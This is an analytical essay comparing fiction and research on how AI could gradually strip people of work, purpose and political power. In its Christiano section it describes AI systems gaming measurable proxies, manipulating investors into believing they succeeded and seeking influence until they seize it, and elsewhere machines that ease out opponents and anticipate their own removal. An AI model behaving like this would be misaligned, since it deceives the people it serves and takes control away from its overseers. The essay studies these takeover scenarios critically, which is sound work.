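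Several details in the essay undermine this. Companies would compete for customers by building ever better models of human psychology, and he says they would be "just doing their job" when they steered people "like adults redirecting toddlers". People managed this way by their own suppliers may not use their votes very effectively. Companies would also leave communities that taxed them too heavily, and poorer countries could attract them with low taxes because "a trained population will no longer be a requirement". He presents robots serving as "sleepless sentries" and "prescient detectives" as protection against violent people, but in *Manna* similar machines keep the poor in terrafoam.

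Moravec had most of the premises of *The Intelligence Curse* in 1993. He expected that industry would stop needing educated people, that companies could leave and that no crowd could overpower the guards. He concluded that people would vote themselves an income, because he never asked why those in charge would go on holding elections. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) admitted that distance could weaken the arrangement, though he applied this only to the solar system. Space divisions whose parent firms had failed would rarely meet situations where their built-in laws applied, and those laws would matter less and less as the divisions redesigned themselves with no human voters to direct them.

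### An elite that needs nobody

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, gave a blunt account of machines under control in his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. He killed three people and injured many others with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995, and American newspapers printed the manifesto in 1995 after he threatened further attacks. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read a passage from it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found out who had written it only when he turned the page. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes, which included an attack on one of Joy's friends, but said he saw merit in the reasoning of that passage.

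The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people and considers two cases. In the first, people let the machines decide because their decisions give better results. Without any handover or seizure of power, society becomes so complicated that people can no longer run it, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Forster's underground city has reached roughly this point when its music starts to go wrong.

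In Kaczynski's second case, people keep control of the machines. Ordinary people may control their own cars and computers, but "a tiny elite" controls the large systems. Since nobody needs their work, the masses become "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might kill them, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. A soft-hearted elite would act as "good shepherds", meeting everybody's physical needs, finding each person a wholesome hobby and treating anyone who was dissatisfied. He thought such people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

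Kaczynski covers livelihood, purpose and power in a few hundred words, and he connects the loss of work to the loss of power, a link Wiener and Moravec missed. But he moves too quickly. The elite controls the large systems from the start, "just as it is today", and he never explains how voters lost control of it. The outcome then depends entirely on the elite's temperament. He does not allow for a divided elite like the committee in *AI 2027*, for pensioners who outvote their rulers, or for unions that win ownership in time.

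Joy didn't pursue the second case very far. Most of his essay is about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots that could copy themselves, with which one accident or one malicious person could do enormous damage. He recommended giving up some lines of research. He also asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which surprised Joy. Vashti's story suggests that this need not be comforting, because she is used to depending on the Machine.

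### Bostrom's first two papers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the study of extreme risks much of its vocabulary. His "Existential Risks" (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Some of his examples involve machines that work as intended. In one, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. If the machine is powerful enough to take over the world, the future reflects only the values of its owners or designers. Bostrom calls this a "shriek", an outcome in which civilisation reaches a very advanced state but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.

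The group in this example already has the superintelligence, so it can gain power without anyone losing a job. In 2002 Bostrom separated this case, in which the machine obeys, from that of a badly programmed machine, which might turn the solar system into a calculating device to answer a mathematical question. He listed both as possible catastrophes.

Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) considers how competition could shape minds that run on computers and can copy themselves or buy specialised software for particular mental tasks. In one scenario, minds that hand some of their thinking to more efficient programs gain an advantage over those that don't, so they hand over more and more until complex, productive organisations remain with nobody conscious inside them. In a second scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because play, music and conversation use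 resources that a rival could put into growth.

Every participant in these scenarios acts sensibly, and nothing malfunctions. Competition drives the outcome, just as it leads the restaurants in Brain's story to copy Burger-G. Two decades later, Kulveit and colleagues also blamed competition for a gradual loss of human influence. Bostrom's remedy was global coordination strong enough to change what competition rewards. But the scenarios begin with a population of digital minds, so they leave out the cashiers, clerks and voters who would live through the years before that.

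### Yudkowsky on getting what one asked for

Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) is mainly about machines that are indifferent to people and powerful enough to use them as raw material. His goal is "Friendly AI", a machine designed from the start to have good aims. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the purpose of the institute Yudkowsky founded just as narrowly, as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

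But the 2008 chapter distinguishes two ways to fail. In a technical failure, the machine doesn't work as its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to make the wrong thing, so even success helps nobody. Yudkowsky's example is the early communists, who meant well and hadn't yet seen the Soviet Union. Programmers with an equally mistaken theory of what is good for people could build a machine that carried it out faithfully. Sledge in "With Folded Hands" is such a programmer, and his humanoids are a philosophical failure.

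Yudkowsky's category doesn't cover Joe Garcia, though. Philosophical failure is a mistake about what would benefit humanity, whereas Garcia was trying to benefit Burger-G and was right about how to do it. Yudkowsky assumes that the builders want to help everyone and considers whether they know how.

### Horses, rentiers and emulated workers

Bostrom returned to competition in *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of the book deals with one dominant machine and how to control it, but chapter 11 considers the multipolar case, in which no single machine dominates, and compares workers with horses. Better carriages and ploughs at first made horses more useful, but cars and tractors later replaced the horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of the surplus animals to meatpackers.

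Unlike horses, people can own things. Bostrom notes that owners of capital have long received roughly 30% of world income and workers about 70%. If machines can do all work cheaply, wages fall to what it costs to run a machine, and nearly all income goes to capital. As an invented example, suppose world income rises from 100 to 1,000. Capital's income rises from 30 to nearly 1,000, and the income of someone who owns a thousandth of the capital rises from 0.03 to nearly 1. Someone who lived entirely on wages ends up with almost nothing. Mean income has risen tenfold, but each household's income depends on what it owned beforehand or what a government pays it.

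Bostrom then adds population growth. If people or digital minds multiply faster than wealth, income per head falls back towards subsistence, and he pictures most humans as poor and living off savings or state support. He says people would prosper if they remained the owners, but he says much less about why they would remain so. Once workers cannot strike, their shares and pensions are safe only if the law protects them, and the chapter doesn't explain why those who enforce the law would keep protecting people they no longer need.

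In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which "ems" fill every occupation, including management. An em is a computer emulation of a particular human brain and can do the original person's job. Firms can copy their best workers without limit, so an em's pay falls close to the cost of running it. Most ems are copied from the thousand or so people best suited to the work. Ordinary humans live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments, but those without assets, charity or government support could starve.

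Hanson argues that the ems would not simply take the retired humans' property, because they rely on contracts and property law to keep the peace among themselves, and robbing one group would weaken the institutions that protect the rest. Foreign investors have this kind of protection today. The argument is serious, though rulers have often taken property from an unpopular minority while still respecting everyone else's. Hanson also thinks the em era might last only a year or two of ordinary time before something stranger replaces it, so the humans' retirement could be short too. He says that his subject is the ems and that he gives humans little attention.

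### Accidents and the control problem

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, helped turn worries about AI into experiments that ordinary machine-learning researchers could run. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as cases in which a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, hide a mess instead of cleaning it, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying new methods.

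Manna's instructions to Jane would pass every test in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because the restroom gets clean, nothing breaks and the employer is pleased. The paper's example of an office-cleaning robot does not mention the person who used to clean the office. By the paper's definition, her dismissal could not be an accident, because the robot's buyer expected it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues knew they were leaving this out. They list other problems for other researchers, including abuse of AI and how to predict and respond to its economic and social consequences.

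Definitions of the broader "control problem" show a similar pattern. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects several dozen of them, mostly from earlier work. Many treat humanity as one party with one set of wishes, referring to human values, human supremacy or what "we humans" want. Others name only the system's users, operators or creators. One exception is Gordon Worley's definition, which includes the question, "Will AI do things some specific humans don't want if other specific humans do?" This describes Canis's position exactly, and Worley treats it as one of several reasons why alignment is hard to define.

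There are decent reasons for this narrowing. If a machine kills everybody, the distribution of wages no longer matters, so it may be right to study that danger first. A programmer can do something about a reward that a robot learns to cheat, but has no special knowledge of pensions. Labour economists were already studying automation. But with the subjects divided this way, each group could regard the connection between lost work and lost power as somebody else's subject.

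### What each analysis covered

The table shows what each writer assumed about control, which losses they named and how fully they explained why one loss would lead to another.

| Analysis | Who controls the machines | Losses named | Steps from one loss to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | Does not ask | Livelihood, for a time; purpose | Abundance ends the need to work, and purpose goes with it |
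| Wiener, 1949 and 1950 | Industrialists, or a group that wants to rule | Livelihood; power | Lost wages lead to a depression; no link to power |
| Good, 1959 and 1966 | "Us", if the machine is docile | None; the end of work is a benefit | None |
| Moravec, 1993 and 1994 | Voters, through tax and built-in laws | Livelihood, which pensions replace | Voters win back their lost income; he does not ask how they could lose the vote |
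| Kaczynski, 1995 | A tiny elite, or in effect the machines | All three | Unneeded people become a burden on the elite; asserted in a sentence |
| Bostrom, 2002 | In one scenario, the first superintelligence's owners | Power | None from lost work |
| Bostrom, 2004 | Competing digital minds | Purpose, in the widest sense | Competition removes whatever doesn't pay |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Well-meaning programmers, if they succeed | None separately | None |
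| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 11 | Owners of capital | Livelihood | Wages vanish, then population growth eats up other income |
| Hanson, 2016 | Emulated people, through markets | Livelihood; a part in running the economy | Wages vanish, and people depend on investments and the law |
| Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016 | The designers, apart from accidents | None | None |

### Four possible omissions

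The clearest gap in these analyses is the step from lost work to lost political power. Kaczynski asserted that one leads to the other, Wiener discussed both without connecting them, and Moravec laid out most of the evidence but drew a cheerful conclusion. Bostrom and Hanson, who wrote later and more carefully, worked out what happens to wages but then relied on property rights they had not shown to be secure. The stories explain this step only a little better. Marshall Brain skips the years in which voters let it happen, and Vonnegut doesn't explain how the vote in his America came to mean so little.

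Keynes treated loss of purpose as a harm in its own right twenty-two years before *Player Piano*. Later analysts dropped it, probably in part because of the scale on which they worked. Bostrom's test for an existential risk is a drastic and permanent loss of potential, and a town of bored, well-fed people doesn't obviously meet it. Evidence about loss of purpose is also harder to get. Moravec, for example, dismisses the worry with a paragraph on hunter-gatherers. The comparison is fair up to a point, but hunter-gatherers are not idle in the relevant sense, because other people need the food they gather.

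Analysts went further than most of the stories in describing how the people in charge could themselves be displaced. Moravec expected companies to run without human managers while their owners merely collected dividends. In Hanson's scenario, ems (computer emulations of human brains) take the bosses' jobs, and Bostrom describes digital minds that delegate until nobody is left to give orders. In Kaczynski's first case, people drift into dependence while they are still nominally in charge. The owners in Brain's story stay in control. Vonnegut comes closer to the analysts, because Halyard and Bud Calhoun are thrown out by their own system, but Kroner and a few other senior men still choose who runs Pittsburgh.

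Wiener's factory owners and Moravec's persuasive companies both cause harm without an accident or ill intent, and Bostrom's 2004 paper describes this kind of harm most fully. By 2016 a safety researcher could study accidents and leave abuse to experts in security and policy, but this harm fits neither category. Burger-G's software, for example, does what its designers expected, so it has had no accident, and a court would struggle to call running a restaurant efficiently abuse. Bostrom had stated the idea clearly, but it was missing from the list of problems people were working on, more because of how those problems were categorized than because nobody had thought of it.

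### Christiano's "What failure looks like"

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published "What failure looks like" in March 2019. He began by doubting the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its creators by surprise. The first half of his post describes a catastrophe so slow that educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong. The second half describes systems that seek influence for themselves and might eventually seize it.

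The problem arises because machines learn most easily to achieve what somebody can measure. It is easier to train a system to lower the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. At first the measure and the real goal improve together, so the systems are useful and people get richer. As the systems improve, they find ways to raise or lower the measure without advancing the goal. A police force run like this could end up suppressing complaints, and companies that maximise profit could come to rely on manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Each attempted fix adds another measure, which a later system learns to satisfy.

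Christiano also describes investors who own shares in ever more profitable firms and try to use the money to change the world. Their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Garcia would be as easy to deceive as anyone in his restaurants. In Christiano's account, human reasoning gradually becomes unable to compete with methods that improve by trial and error, and people lose any real influence over where society is going.

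These machines are not quite obedient in the way Manna is. Garcia wants lower costs and gets them, while Christiano's investors get a report that resembles what they want. Such a system isn't intent-aligned by Christiano's definition, because it isn't trying to do what its commander wants. Still, people could end up with such a system even if its builders met the standards of the day and nobody wished anyone harm. Christiano hardly discusses jobs. In his account, people lose power because the systems that inform them also manage their impressions. He leaves open what would happen to people whom neither the systems nor their owners had reason to please.

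## What the stories share, where they differ, and how they compare with the theory of gradual disempowerment

Christiano's 2019 account names no firm, town or employee, so a reader has to imagine who loses what. The stories supply those details. The table compares the stories on the same five questions.

| Story | Who commands the machines? | What do people lose first? | By what steps? | Why does nobody stop it? | Can people undo it? |
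|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" (1909) | A committee in name; in practice, the Machine's existing routines | Strength and skill | Each new comfort makes a skill or safeguard seem useless | Few people miss what goes | Perhaps, on the surface |
| "The Machine" (1935) | An order from makers on another planet | Skill | The Machine does all the work, then leaves | Life is easy | Yes, after great violence |
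| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | A written rule | Livelihood | Free trials, bankruptcies, bans, operations | Customers gain at first; rebels undergo surgery | Nobody manages it |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | A rule, as the Machines read it | Power | The Machines plan the economy and ease out opponents | Most people live well and don't know | No, if Calvin is right |
| *Player Piano* (1952) | Senior managers | Jobs, and the purpose they gave | Recordings replace machinists; tests sort everyone else | Managers believe in the system; the revolt collapses | Legally yes, but nobody has a plan |
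| "The Midas Plague" (1954) | Government planners | A say over how to live | Robots overproduce, so the state makes people consume | Planners value output for its own sake | In part, once robots do the consuming |
| *Manna*, United States (2003) | Owners of firms | Managers' jobs, then other workers' bargaining power | Headsets, shared records, robots, welfare housing | Firms must compete; later, robots guard the poor | Only by leaving |
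| *Manna*, Australia (2003) | Shareholders, in equal shares | Possibly the freedom to break a rule | Implants, then referees | Residents like the life | Unclear |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (2025) | A committee of executives and officials | Power | Rival firms merge, then machines take the jobs | Incomes are generous and few people know how the committee works | Yes, while its members disagree |
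| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) | Any firm or shopper | Livelihood | Layoffs pay for AI, which allows more layoffs | A firm that stops loses to one that doesn't | Yes, if the government redistributes in time |

### Sensible steps and weaker resistance

In most of these stories, the people who take each step have good reasons. Underhill's customer wants her money back because she has seen a better machine. A firm in Citrini's story that keeps its staff loses sales to one that doesn't, and Bud Calhoun enjoys building things. These reasons call for different remedies. A law that bound every restaurant chain could have removed the pressure to copy Burger-G, since no chain would have lost by waiting. Such a law would not help Forster's people, who have no rivals and stop visiting the surface because they no longer care to go.

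Some of the steps are cruel. Forster's officials kill strong babies, and the police in *Manna* jail anyone who talks about a protest. These measures keep an existing arrangement in place, but without them Forster's people would still forget how the Machine works and Brain's cashiers would still lose their jobs.

The first loss usually makes the next one harder to resist. The machinists of Ilium could stop the factory until managers recorded Rudy Hertz's work on tape. Underhill needs credit to compete with the humanoids, and his bank cuts him off because the humanoids are already winning. But people sometimes lose power before they lose work, or without losing work at all. In *AI 2027*, the committee gains control of most of America's advanced AI before most people have lost their jobs, and Asimov's citizens keep their jobs but lose their say over the economy. So a country could protect every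 job and still lose control to a small committee.

Few of the commanders mean any harm. Joe Garcia wants his restaurants to be clean and quick, Kroner thinks he is serving civilisation, and Sledge wanted to protect people. Replacing such commanders would often change little. Paul Proteus, who runs the Ilium Works and sympathises with Homestead, still can't hire Bud. The committee in *AI 2027* is an exception, because the election is fair only as long as most of its members want it to be.

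### Comfort, control and revolt

People end up comfortable when something makes those who command the machines share the output. In *Player Piano* the government taxes the machines, and the humanoids' rule requires them to look after everybody. In the American half of *Manna*, nothing requires the owners to provide more than terrafoam housing. The machines in *Player Piano*'s Ilium are no worse than those in *Manna*'s Cary, so the difference comes from law and politics.

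Human commanders also behave differently from a written rule. A rule cannot profit, which is one reason the humanoids can seize every business and still provide for everyone, whereas Garcia benefits from the wages he saves. Nobody can talk the humanoids out of the Prime Directive, but human commanders can quarrel, resign or change sides, as Paul does, and the members of the committee in *AI 2027* may go to the press.

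In every story with living commanders, the people at the top keep control of the machines, except possibly in Brain's Australia, where nobody can reprogram the referees. Most of the stories in which no living person is in charge begin that way, because the makers left their machines running on an order. Only Forster shows people at the top gradually losing control.

Poverty doesn't predict revolt in these stories. The well-fed people of Vonnegut's Homestead blow up a sewage plant, while the residents of terrafoam in *Manna*, who have far more to complain about, do nothing because robots surround them. Kuno rebels alone, and the humanoids and Asimov's Machines defeat anyone who opposes them. The Homestead rebels have the best chance, since they face no robot guards and the soldiers at home carry wooden rifles, but they waste it by getting drunk and not agreeing on a plan.

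### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, cultures and states have served people at all. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The systems have also needed people, as Ilium once needed its machinists, and this need created a selfish reason to treat people well. Drago and Laine make this point about states, and Kulveit and colleagues make it about economies and cultures too. *Position*, the version of their paper for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, gives this need as the main reason, calling the arrangement "stable only because of the necessity of human participation".

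Earlier machines took over some kinds of work and left people others to move to, but Kulveit and colleagues consider AI that could replace people in nearly all kinds of work, including management, government and art. In Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, Lasher describes a similar problem on a smaller scale when he explains why Ilium can't support a repair shop for every man the Works has laid off.

Competition makes it hard to refuse to replace people with machines, as when Burger-G's rivals copy Manna. But Ilium's managers keep automating even though they have no competitors, so belief can drive the process too.

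The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have depended on living people to spread them, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear. If machines write, select and increasingly respond to what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Forster comes closest to this when the public's distaste for the surface leads the Committee to abolish respirators.

Sharma and colleagues raise the possibility of a link between such large changes and ordinary conversations with an assistant. People working with AI might work faster than they would alone but produce work that reflects their own values less faithfully. If employers prefer the faster teams, a growing share of important work could express values that nobody quite holds.

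*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a more bureaucratic version of the argument about the state than Drago and Laine do. Public outrage focuses on a few issues, so human deliberation looks slow and poor. Officials then reasonably hand more decisions to AI, people get out of practice at making them, and eventually nobody can challenge the results. Citizens keep their votes throughout. Halyard glimpses this when he listens to the President and realises that politics and government have little to do with each other. Each step is plausible, but the one from being out of practice to being unable to object is large, since patients who could never perform surgery still sue surgeons.

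### How the losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of power would be hard to stop because trouble in one system weakens the others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but by then the firms that gain from replacing people would have more money to influence the law and public opinion, and the resulting laws would make those firms richer still. This could explain what happens in the years that Brain skips, though the paper argues for this process without documenting a country where it has happened.

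Like several of the earlier analysts, Kulveit and colleagues expect even the people at the top to hand over decisions until they are in charge only in name. The paper also proposes remedies, such as measuring how much influence people still have in each system and limiting how much AI can gain, whereas most of the novelists describe only the harm.

The stories cover things that the theory leaves out or barely treats. Kulveit and colleagues judge disempowerment by how much influence people lose, so by their account a town whose residents vote and own the machines but can't think how to fill their days would have little to fear. Much of Vonnegut's novel is about such days. The stories also show procedures that an outsider could look for, such as the form on Underhill's desk and the paragraph of the manual that Manna reads to Canis. The theory's "pressure to reduce human involvement" is harder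 to spot in a workplace. Forster adds the danger that the service everyone depends on may break, which has little to do with anyone's incentives.

### Would an honest adviser prevent it?

The strongest objection to the theory is that people with good AI would see the loss coming. Tom Davidson, who writes about the risk of people using AI to seize power, made this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough. He argues that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If their AI is aligned, they can ask assistants smarter than any human where events are heading, and the assistants will truthfully tell them that they are about to lose everything. The group is small enough to reach an agreement, and AI could help them do it.

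Davidson also doubts that people as a whole would lose their economic power. Wages would vanish, but if AI systems earn and own nothing, all the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them heavily. He accepts that a small number of owners would then hold most of the wealth. He thinks the likely results are power concentrated in a few hands or a catastrophe with misaligned AI. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either.

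Defenders of the theory usually answer by pointing to competition. Suppose two rival groups each have an excellent AI. One group asks its AI for as much power as possible by the end of the week, and the other asks for the same, provided that its people stay in charge. The defenders expect the first group to win because its AI has one fewer constraint. The sceptics reply that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for the second group and let its people decide what to do with the winnings. They argue that keeping those people alive and occasionally consulting them would take only a tiny share of a huge economy.

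The dispute therefore depends on how much human control slows a group down, which nobody has measured. If it causes a single delay while developers make sure that their AI is trustworthy, a careful group could survive. If it slows the group every week, because people are slow and rivals don't wait for them, careful groups will keep shrinking. In either case, a court or government could remove the disadvantage by holding careful groups and their rivals to the same rules. That works for restaurants in one country, but it is much harder between the United States and China.

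Another reply is that some people would have much better advisers than others. A government might keep the most capable systems for itself and forbid the public versions to help organise a serious protest. An adviser also can't give its user the means to act. For example, while the leading AI companies were private, most people couldn't buy their shares directly, however good the advice they received. Knowledge can also achieve little when people don't agree, as decades of detailed scientific warnings about climate change have shown.

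Defenders add that an AI working for a ministry would obey the ministry, whose interests can differ from the minister's. Rulers have kept their titles after losing power before. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say over the rates. But this example also supports the sceptics, because English kings did not lose their powers without noticing. Parliament fought and executed one, and drove out another. This fits Davidson's point that people with armies tend to resist losing their position.

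The stories help to show where honest advice would matter. Forster's Central Committee depends on the same air supply as everybody else, so an adviser that could explain the state of the Mending Apparatus might have saved nearly everyone. In *Player Piano*, Paul already understands what is wrong but doesn't know what to do about it. An adviser to Garcia would correctly tell him to install Manna. An honest adviser to a firm in Citrini's story would have to tell it to dismiss its staff before its rivals do, and also that the economy will collapse if every firm does the same, which is a warning only a government can act on.

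So good advice protects people best when those who receive it would suffer from the outcome and can act together to prevent it. The objection is strong against the claim that everybody will lose power, including the few who command the machines. It is much weaker in the case of Jane, who cleans the restroom on the software's instructions. The best advice she could get is to vote for a tax on robots before they arrive, and that would help only if millions of others did the same. Davidson more or less accepts this, since he finds the theory much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose out while a few owners keep control, which is close to what happens in the American half of *Manna*.

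Davidson also makes the best case he can for the opposite side. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. People who hand more decisions to AI get ahead, and come to believe that doing so is right. Most stop wanting an AI that warns them about this, so an honest adviser can't help them. Those who still want one deploy less AI and fall behind. Sharma and colleagues' study lends this a little support, since some users in it rated conversations above average after adopting false beliefs.

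### People who fight back

*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 paper by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios for a different omission. Jedlička examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He finds that both include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. In his view, both treat people as onlookers.

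Jedlička lists several ways in which people could change the course of events. They act on their interpretation of what is happening, even a mistaken one, as depositors do when a rumour makes them empty a sound bank. They also form movements. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Others will defend AI because they depend on it for their jobs or for company. Countries will also differ, since the European Union has stronger job protection than the United States and China's government controls its economy more tightly.

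His term "social singularity" means the point at which the reaction to powerful AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development. People's expectation of such AI is enough to cause this, so it can happen before the AI exists. A forecast of disempowerment could therefore prevent the disempowerment.

The historical cases support only part of this. They show that people resist, but the machine-breakers had little direct effect and the machines stayed. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can entrench those in power for decades, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt and expect AI-run security forces to contain it, but Jedlička thinks they treat it too briefly. His criticism makes a smooth decline look unlikely, but it offers much less evidence about who would win.

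*Manna* does worst by this standard. Half of American workers lose their jobs, yet Brain mentions no strike and no election fought over it. He does imagine two countries taking different paths, but the Australian one starts with a private purchase, and no movement plays a part in it. *Player Piano* does much better, with riots, laws against sabotage, a rebellion and a managerial class that defends the system out of sincere belief. Vonnegut also includes people who don't fit neatly into Jedlička's two camps of AI loyalists and radicals, since the men mending the Orange-O machine were on the rebels' side the night before. Citrini's memo is a small example of people acting on expectations, because investors reacted in 2026 to its account of a slump in 2028.

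### Exact definitions of losing control

Several papers in 2026 tried to define what people would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control for humanity as a whole as the shared ability to "set and reset goals" that determine its future. Nobody runs humanity, so its goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions, and it can lose control through many small and often sensible acts of delegation. The citizens in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" may be perfectly happy with the Machines' goals, but they have no way to reset them.

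The same paper attributes much of humanity's resilience to having many separate parts that don't all fail for the same reason. Forster's civilisation depends on a single Machine, so when the Machine fails, the whole civilisation fails with it. The merger in *AI 2027* removes a similar protection.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses both meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions doesn't count while people can still change the objectives or replace the system. They use H for the amount of influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence, and Q for the probability that people avoid losing it permanently. H is uncalibrated, so it can't be used to measure influence, but separating it from Q clears up a confusion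 in the stories. Vashti's H is close to 0, but if Kuno is right about the people on the surface, Q for humanity was fairly high all along. In Asimov's world, H may be equally low and Q is far lower, because the Machines foresee attempts to remove them.

The definition fits *Manna* less well. The American owners have enormous influence, so humanity as a whole has not lost control, although nearly everyone in terrafoam has. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that H does not specify how influence is divided among people. Most of the stories with living commanders are about that division.

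A formal model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) works at the scale of one person, whose AI can do nothing except give advice. Following the advice gives the adviser more weight later on. The paper's index of disempowerment is

D = A − E

where A is what the person could have achieved without the adviser and E is what they can expect on their actual path. Both use the person's original goals, so an adviser can't improve the score by persuading someone to want less. The operation on Sledge would therefore not count as a benefit merely because it left him content.

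The index counts the benefits of a benevolent adviser, so a person can score as better off even as what she could secure alone shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Vashti could have reached 10 on her own and that life with the Machine is worth 12 to her. Then D is −2, meaning she is better off, though what she could secure without the Machine has fallen from 10 to 3. If the Machine fails without warning, E drops to 3 and D rises to 7. The paper treats this shrinking fallback as a loss in its own right, one that can occur while a person's goals stay the same, and finds that an outside limit on the adviser's weight can contain it. For Vashti, such a limit might have been a rule requiring everyone to spend a week each year on the surface with a respirator.

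## How much a story can show about the future

Vashti, Rudy Hertz and Steven Canis are fictional, so it isn't obvious what their losses can tell anyone about real ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake of treating such characters as evidence "generalization from fictional evidence". He first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461), and made the full case in an essay four years later.

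### Arguing from *The Terminator*

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) says that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated the films as history rather than prophecy, asking whether AI hadn't led to nuclear war "in *The Terminator*". Yudkowsky once did the same. In an argument about brain implants, somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel whose implants hadn't made him very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about someone who didn't exist.

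Yudkowsky gives several reasons to distrust such arguments. Storytellers need an exciting plot, and the most likely futures may not be exciting. A novelist also has to choose a single line of events and can't write "I don't know" partway through. Yudkowsky parodies the alternative with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Because the story shows only one outcome, readers can't tell how confident the author was. *Manna* would read the same whether Brain thought terrafoam was nearly certain or had a one-in-fifty chance.

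Yudkowsky also objects to starting a discussion by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix*. Most of the work in thinking about the future is picking out the few possibilities that deserve attention, and that question skips it. The conversation then turns to who would win the war. Stories about obedient machines correct the bias toward war but introduce another. Someone who has just read *Manna* will look for headsets and robot guards, and could easily miss firms that quietly stop hiring beginners. Yudkowsky was describing his own conversations, though, and in Cave and Dihal's survey more people had heard of the fear of obsolescence than of the fear of an uprising.

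### Why details persuade

Details make a story more convincing, but each added detail usually makes the story less likely to come true. It can't make the story more likely, because every future that fits the detailed version also fits the version without that detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

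In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their estimates averaged 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. Their estimates averaged 0.47%, more than three times as high. (Both averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely a suspension would be if the invasion happened, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both events happening.

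Each group saw only one version, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nothing prompted the first group to take the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. A better explanation for the gap may be that the invasion reminded the second group of a cause the first had overlooked. In that case, 0.14% was too low and the scenario made the forecast more accurate. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which was nearer the truth.

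Motives have a similar effect. Students read about Mr. P., a convicted smuggler under police investigation, and ranked several possible police conclusions by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Novelists supply motives constantly. Bud Calhoun's love of gadgets makes his story believable, but it doesn't show how many real engineers would automate their own jobs.

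A story with many steps can therefore feel likely when it isn't. The table shortens the American half of *Manna* and gives each step an invented 80% chance of happening, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Most large employers manage their staff by software | 80% | 80% |
| Low-paid workers lose their bargaining power | 80% | 64% |
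| Robots replace most of those workers | 80% | 51% |
| Governments don't share out the owners' gains | 80% | 41% |
| People without work lose any effective vote | 80% | 33% |

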